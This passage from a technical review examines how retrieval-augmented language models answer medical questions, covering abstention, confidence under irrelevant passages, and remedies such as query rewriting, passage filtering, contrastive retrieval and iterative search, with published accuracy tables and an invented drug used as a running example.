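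The study measures coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Abstention is useful if risk falls as coverage falls. On PubMedQA and on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the full system made fewer errors at moderate coverage, even where its overall accuracy hardly improved. The choice of language model often mattered less than the rules for abstaining.

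Without the step that splits the question, the benefit seems to disappear. GPT-5.2 then had an accuracy of 55% on PubMedQA, which is an error rate of 45%. When a fifth of the questions were left out, the error rate on the rest was 47%, so leaving them out removed no more errors than chance would. GPT-5.2 is much newer than the models in MedRGB, so this result is the best sign that a stronger model alone doesn't solve the problem.

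Another approach is to detect questions the system isn't meant to handle. *Energy Landscapes Enable Reliable Abstention in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) gives each query an "energy" score. The system sends low-energy queries to the language model and either abstains on high-energy ones or passes them to a person. This could stop a system built on guidelines for one specialty from answering questions about another. It is less suited to the corbetine case, where the question is within the system's field but the search returned evidence about the wrong patients.

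### Does confidence fall when the passages are irrelevant?

An irrelevant passage adds no evidence for a model's answer, so it shouldn't raise the model's confidence. But *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (2025) found that, on general-knowledge questions, common measures of uncertainty gave low values once the prompt contained retrieved text, whether or not the text was relevant. The paper set out five conditions that a sound measure should meet, and no existing measure met all five.

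Copying could explain part of this. One way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question several times and see how much the answers differ. Without retrieved passages, a model that doesn't know the dose of corbetine might answer 5 mg, 10 mg and 20 mg on different attempts. With the trial in children in its prompt, it might copy 10 mg from that unsuitable passage every time, and its estimated uncertainty would fall.

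Correcting the measures for retrieved text made them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For Llama 2 on one question set, the corrected measures either did better than the same measures without retrieval or came closer to them than the uncorrected ones did. This implies that retrieval had made the uncorrected measures less informative, at least for that model.

*Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) studied the same question in medicine. Its researchers expected that documents supporting the right answer would raise a model's confidence, possibly by more than its accuracy. To separate the effects of good and bad text, they added irrelevant documents to the prompt in some tests and used only documents directly related to the answer in others. They concluded that a model's output probabilities can help developers choose a suitable model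 for RAG. That makes sense only if models differ in how their confidence responds, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

The way researchers compute confidence can also hide a model's uncertainty. Han and colleagues found that models stayed confident when given a wrong page, but they used only the probabilities of "YES" and "NO" and rescaled them to add up to 100%. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 2% to YES, 0.1% to NO, and nearly all the rest to replies such as "The evidence is unclear". After rescaling, its confidence in YES is 95%. Nothing suggests that this happened often in their tests, but their measure couldn't have detected it.

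A model's confidence could still help decide, before any search, which questions need one. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* tested how well confidence predicts whether an answer is right. The AUROC was 0.891 on MMLU-Pro and 0.781 on MedQA, but only 0.506, or about chance, on MedXpertQA. The benefit from retrieval followed the opposite order and was largest on MedXpertQA.

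Three question sets are too few to establish a general rule, but the MedXpertQA result is a serious problem for any system that searches only when the model is unsure. Without retrieval, the model got about 85% of those questions wrong, and its confidence did not predict which ones.

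## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

The best-supported remedy is to rewrite the search query and filter the results. With both steps, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MedMCQA was 64.8%, compared with 62.0% with ordinary retrieval and 52.8% without retrieval. GPT-4o gained less, and only on the harder question sets. Researchers have tested hardly any remedies against false passages.

| Remedy | Extra model calls per question | Useful evidence it can lose | Tested with false text? |
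|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the query | 1 | Passages that disagree with the model's first answer | No |
| Steering the search away from a likely wrong answer | 1 | Passages that discuss the right and wrong answers together | No |
| Filtering the passages | 1 short call per passage | About a third of the relevant passages | No |
| Correcting labelled examples | 1 per retrieved example | Correct labels that the corrector changes | Wrong labels only |
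| Training with irrelevant passages | None after training | Good passages that the model learns to ignore | No |
| Searching in several rounds | About 10 per round | Pages that the filter drops or a revised query misses | No |
| Skipping unnecessary searches | Up to 1, to estimate confidence | Everything the search would have found | No |

### Searching with the model's own answer

Because long patient histories make poor search queries, Kim and colleagues first have the model answer the question step by step without passages, then use that answer as the search query. For the corbetine question, the model might write that the kidneys clear the drug, so a patient with severe kidney disease should start at 5 mg. A search with this text should find the dosing advice for kidney patients and not the study of hip replacements. The same model then answers again with the new passages in its prompt.

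The team retrieved 256 passages for each MedQA question. An automatic filter classified 32% of them as relevant when the query was the model's answer and 13% when it was the original question. These shares are approximate because the filter makes many mistakes.

A wrong first answer can lead the search to text that repeats the error. If the model first writes that kidney disease doesn't matter and the dose is 20 mg, the search will favour the false passage that makes the same claim. The second answer will then seem better supported than the first without being any more accurate.

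The model also sees the answer options when it writes its first answer, so the query can name one of them. Doctors' questions come without options, so rewriting the query may help less outside exams.

### Removing irrelevant passages

Kim and colleagues built their filter by training Llama-3.1-8B on the experts' judgements of 3,200 pairs of questions and passages. The filter takes one pair at a time and outputs "Yes" if the passage contains supporting evidence and "No" if it doesn't. The team also tested Llama and GPT-4o as filters without this training.

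The trained filter had a precision of 59% and a recall of 66%. The table converts the published figures into numbers of passages for an average question, which had 16 passages in the expert study.

| Filter | Relevant passages kept (of 3.5) | Irrelevant passages kept (of 12.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 2.3 | 1.6 |

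Training made Llama better at both removing noise and keeping relevant passages. GPT-4o removed the most noise but discarded two-thirds of the relevant passages, so a stronger model isn't necessarily a better filter.

The experts had labelled passages as irrelevant if they contradicted the right answer, so the filter had some chance of learning to reject false text. But the filter receives only the question and the passage, so it could reject the claim that all adults should take 20 mg of corbetine only if it had already learned the right dose.

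Two earlier systems used similar ideas. Self-BioRAG (Jeong and colleagues, 2024) learns when to search and then reflects on the results. RAG² (Sohn and colleagues, 2025) filters passages using a rationale, the model's written reasoning about the question. *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* lists published scores for the 7-billion-parameter version of Self-BioRAG, including 43.6% on MedQA and 42.1% on MedMCQA. It gives no matching scores without retrieval, so these figures don't show how much the method helped.

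### Rewriting and filtering together

Kim and colleagues compared standard retrieval, filtering alone, rewriting alone, and filtering and rewriting together on five question sets. They ran each with six values of k, from 1 to 32. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in percent. The four middle columns average the published scores over the six values of k, and the last column gives the highest score for the combination.

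| Question set | No retrieval | Standard | Filter | Rewriting | Both | Both, best k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2 | 65.1 | 68.1 | 70.6 | 72.7 | 76.2 |
| MMLU | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 | 77.1 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.0 | 58.4 | 59.1 | 58.9 | 61.5 | 63.1 |
| MedMCQA | 52.8 | 57.7 | 61.7 | 59.4 | 62.1 | 64.8 |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6 | 15.4 | 16.7 | 16.0 | 17.9 | 21.8 |

On average, the combination beat standard retrieval on every dataset. Rewriting helped more than filtering on MedQA, whose long patient histories contain a lot of text that can be cut. Filtering helped more on MedMCQA, whose questions are short.

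The headline gains are 12.0 points on MedMCQA and 8.2 on MedXpertQA, both with 32 passages. Kim and colleagues tested six passage counts and chose the best after seeing the scores, so a user should expect smaller gains. The average gains across all six counts are 9.3 and 4.3 points. Most of the improvement on MedMCQA also came from retrieval itself. Standard retrieval with 32 passages scored 62.0%, and rewriting and filtering added only 2.8 points.

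MMLU-Pro was the exception, where the combination scored slightly lower on average than no retrieval, and its best score was below the 64.2% that standard retrieval reached with 32 passages.

GPT-4o gained 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA, but nothing on the other three sets, where it already scored between 86% and 93% without retrieval. The p-values for these gains, which measure how easily chance could produce differences that large, are 0.013 and 0.027. Multiplying them by six, a strict correction for choosing among six values of k, gives about 0.08 and 0.16, so the evidence for GPT-4o's gains is weak. Llama's gains remain significant after the same correction on every set except MMLU-Pro.

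The two steps also helped when Kim and colleagues replaced the MedCPT retriever with BM25 or a newer neural retriever.

### Steering the search away from a wrong diagnosis

Rewriting describes what the search should find, but an article on a similar disease may match that description too. *Ruling Out to Rule In* (April 2026), by a different team, introduces contrastive hypothesis retrieval (CHR), which also describes what the search should avoid. A language model reads the question and the options and writes two short texts. The target hypothesis, H⁺, describes the answer it thinks is right, and the mimic hypothesis, H⁻, describes the most plausible wrong one. The retriever then scores each document d:

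S(d) = sim(d, H⁺) − λ × sim(d, H⁻)

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors for two texts point in the same direction. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty and was 1 in the main tests. The answering model receives the five documents with the highest scores.

For the patient who has no uterus because of Müllerian agenesis, an article on her condition might have a similarity of 0.80 with the target and 0.60 with the mimic, while an article on androgen insensitivity might have 0.82 and 0.85 (invented numbers). A search with the target alone would rank the wrong article first, but CHR would give the right article a score of 0.20 and the wrong one −0.03.

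The researchers compared CHR with five other search methods on medical MMLU, MedQA and BioASQ, using MedCPT as the retriever. One was HyDE, which searches with hypothetical answers but has no penalty. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the three sets.

| Answering model | Search with the question | HyDE | CHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2 | 47.7 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0 | 48.1 | 61.4 |
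| Gemma-2-9B | 60.9 | 54.7 | 68.1 |

CHR scored highest in all nine pairings of model and question set. It also beat using the question itself as the search query with three other retrievers. With BM25, HyDE scored slightly higher than CHR on BioASQ (65.2% to 63.4%).

These results don't show that CHR is better than no retrieval, because the study didn't test the models without retrieval. When the search used the question alone, Llama-3-8B got 41.8% on BioASQ, below the 50% expected from guessing on yes/no questions. With CHR, it got 51.5% on MedQA, while in tests by Kim and colleagues the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B got 67.2% without any passages. The models and prompts differ, but Llama-3-8B might well have done better without retrieval.

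In CHR, Qwen2.5-72B wrote the hypotheses given the answer options, and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters then answered the questions. CHR's gain over an ordinary search may therefore come partly from the larger model's knowledge of the answer. The comparison with HyDE is fairer because the same large model wrote HyDE's hypothetical answers.

### When the right and wrong answers are too similar

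The penalty can remove good evidence when papers discuss both answers together. One MedQA question asks which signalling molecule makes immune cells switch to producing the antibodies involved in allergic asthma. The answer is IL-4, and CHR correctly chose IL-13 as the mimic. But many papers cover both molecules, so the penalty pushed down useful articles on IL-4, and the model answered IL-13. With HyDE, the model answered correctly.

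The researchers attribute about 23% of CHR's failures to overlap of this kind. They address it by weakening the penalty when the two hypotheses are similar. In the simplest version, λ becomes 1 − c, where c is the cosine similarity of the hypotheses, so at a similarity of 0.9 the penalty falls to a tenth of its full strength. This requires no extra model calls. The best of three such formulas raised Llama-3-8B's average from 55.0% to 59.8%, though the team identified it from the test scores.

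A doctor reviewed 50 pairs of hypotheses and found the target clinically invalid in three. Among the other 47, the answer was right in 6 of 9 cases with an excellent mimic, 12 of 30 with a good one and 3 of 8 with a poor one. The trend fits the theory, but there are too few cases to confirm it.

CHR can succeed even when the target is wrong. For a question about the risks of the breast cancer drug tamoxifen, the target was the false claim that the drug weakens bones in women past menopause, when it helps preserve them. The mimic was about bleeding from the uterus. By penalizing articles about bleeding, CHR retrieved articles on blood clots, the correct answer.

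False passages could be a bigger problem for CHR. It would rank a false passage lower if the passage resembled the mimic, but if the model had mixed up the right and wrong answers, the same formula would move false passages to the top.

CHR uses little compute for a method of this kind. It needs one call that produces about 300 tokens, while HyDE needs about eight calls and 2,900 tokens.

### Correcting the corpus

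Li and colleagues tried to repair the solved examples in BioRAB. Their detect-and-correct method uses GPT-4 to check the label on each retrieved example and correct it if it is wrong. They tested it on two datasets where every label was wrong. For two others with missing labels, they used a language model to fill them in. The scores are F1 in percent.

| Examples in the prompt | PHarmKG (wrong labels) | BioNLI (wrong labels) | Ade-corpus-v2 (no labels) | SemClass (no labels) |
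|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.60 | 63.20 | 96.40 | 77.66 |
| Damaged | 97.60 | 58.52 | 93.00 | 6.83 |
| Repaired | 97.80 | 72.77 | 94.00 | 75.17 |
| Original, with correct labels | 98.00 | 91.19 | 96.80 | 79.33 |

On BioNLI, the repair recovered 14 of the 33 points between the score with wrong labels and the score with correct ones. Li and colleagues write that the repair outperformed all other retrieval configurations on this dataset, but in their table the original corpus scored higher, at 91.19. On PHarmKG, the repair produced one more correct answer out of 500.

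The recovery on SemClass is less impressive than it looks. A score of 6.83 on a true-or-false task suggests that most replies were in an unusable form, and Li and colleagues found that models added redundant text when the examples had no labels. Adding any label, even a wrong one, might have fixed that. On both datasets with missing labels, models still did worse with the repaired examples than with no examples, so skipping retrieval would have been more accurate and taken less computation.

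Testing only on wrong labels also can't show how often GPT-4 would change labels that were right, which is the method's main risk. BioNLI has only two labels, so a program that reversed every label without reading the text would have corrected the whole corpus. In a real corpus with a few errors, the same program would make nearly all the labels wrong. A fair test would include both right and wrong labels, and count both the right labels that were changed and the wrong ones that were missed.

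Li and colleagues also don't report how well GPT-4 does on the test questions. If GPT-4 can label the examples accurately, it may be simpler to have it answer the questions directly. Correction is more economical if a hospital checks each example once and stores the result, because a smaller model can then use the corrected corpus many times.

### Training the model

Another approach is to train the model on prompts that contain irrelevant passages. Each training example contains a question, its correct answer, and passages that may or may not help. The model learns to use the helpful passages and to answer correctly despite the others.

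Yoran and colleagues found that training a model on 1,000 general-knowledge examples was enough to make it resist irrelevant text while still benefiting from relevant text. They also tested a filter, which kept irrelevant text from lowering accuracy but discarded useful passages. Training doesn't discard passages, but if the training passages that contradict the model's answer are always unhelpful, the model may learn to ignore a new guideline too. The training examples therefore need to include passages that are right when the model is wrong.

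Li and colleagues used a different kind of training to improve negative awareness. It adjusts the numerical representation f of each text to reduce this loss:

loss = max(‖f(x) − f(e⁺)‖ − ‖f(x) − f(e⁻)‖ + 1, 0)

x is the input, e⁺ is a helpful example, e⁻ is an unhelpful one, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two representations. The loss is zero when the helpful example is at least one unit closer to the input than the unhelpful one.

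The training hardly changed the mean of the two awareness rates on the SDoH dataset. The mean was 48.70% before training (from rates of 11.18% and 86.22%) and 49.56% afterwards, both slightly below the 50% that random guessing would give.

The choice of training examples may explain the failure. Li and colleagues picked the unhelpful examples at random from the corpus, but the awareness test uses similar examples with wrong labels. They also note that the input itself usually serves as the helpful example. In that case the distance between the two is zero, so the training only pushes random examples away from the input and never shows the model a wrong label to detect.

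Developers can also use retrieved text to prepare training data instead of putting it in the prompt. Ferrazzi, Soroa and Agerri (2025), in *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each exam question and had Qwen3-32B rewrite them to remove repetition and irrelevant material. Given the right answer, the same model then wrote out the reasoning that leads to it. Fewer than 5% of these explanations reached a wrong answer. The team discarded those and trained smaller models on a selection of the rest.

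Ferrazzi and colleagues tested training on Wikipedia-based reasoning with three question sets in English, Italian and Spanish. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 51.6% after training on questions and answers alone, 54.3% with reasoning written without Wikipedia, and 56.7% with reasoning based on Wikipedia. Training on all three languages together raised the average to 57.6%. They credit Wikipedia with a gain of 3.3 points, but 0.9 of those came from combining the languages.

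A model trained this way has no retrieved passages in its prompt to distract it, and training took only 1.5 hours on two high-end graphics processors. But its knowledge stops at the date of the training text, so unlike RAG, it can't use a guideline published yesterday. The model could also learn any errors in Wikipedia, and the team did not plant false passages to test for this.

### Searching in several rounds

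If the first search misses the evidence, the model can search again with a new query. In *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering*, a model reads images of journal pages and either answers or writes a better query, for up to three rounds, keeping notes on what it has found. One question was which side effect doctors should watch for in a woman with lupus who was starting hydroxychloroquine. The first search found pages on doses and uses. The model then searched for eye damage and screening guidelines, found a monitoring schedule, and answered correctly.

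Across four question sets, average accuracy was 72.8% without retrieval and 76.1% with a single search. Allowing more rounds of search raised it to 77.6%, and carrying notes from one round to the next raised it to 78.6%. These scores come from one run without confidence intervals, so gains of 1.0 to 1.5 points are only suggestive.

Each round takes ten model calls. Eight calls rank batches of page summaries, one merges the rankings, and one reads the best pages and either answers or writes a new query. A round took about 16 seconds on four graphics processors. The system answered 61% of questions after one round, 25% after two and 14% after three, an average of about 15 calls and 24 seconds per question. The second round corrected 7.6% of the MedQA errors left by the first, and the third corrected another 2.5%, so stopping after two rounds would keep most of the benefit.

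New queries can also drift off topic, which was the main cause of about 15% of the system's errors on MedQA, or roughly 39 questions. Multiple rounds and notes together produced a net gain of about 46 correct answers on the same set, so preventing drift could help nearly as much. That is an upper limit, because the model searched again on those 39 questions and might have got many of them wrong without another search.

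The filter lost more answers than drift did. Recall of relevant pages was 89.4% among the first 2,000 candidates but 72.4% among the 100 that the filter kept. Some loss is unavoidable with such a large cut. A new round can recover a lost page only if the search finds it again and the filter keeps it.

### Skipping the search

A system can avoid retrieval noise by skipping retrieval on questions that the model can answer unaided. In the MedQA test from *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, a perfect rule for when to search would have kept the 23 answers that retrieval corrected and avoided the 17 that it made wrong, raising accuracy from 74.6% to about 81%. On MedXpertQA, the same rule would have raised accuracy only from 26.0% to about 29%, because retrieval made few correct answers wrong there.

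No rule yet exists for deciding which questions need a search. Searching only when the model is unsure would skip many useful searches on MedXpertQA, because the model's confidence there doesn't predict its errors. Always searching is therefore safer for questions that hard.

Kim and colleagues suggest that developers test retrieval on a small set of their own questions before deciding whether to use it. A small test will reveal a large effect, such as a gain of 20 points on research questions, but detecting a small effect takes far more questions. If retrieval changes 22% of outcomes and raises accuracy by two points, as in the invented 100-question example, a developer would need about 4,300 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level.

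A system that searches only when the model is unsure avoids false passages when it skips the search, but it also misses corrections. If the model is confident in an outdated dose of corbetine, the system will never retrieve the guideline that changed it.
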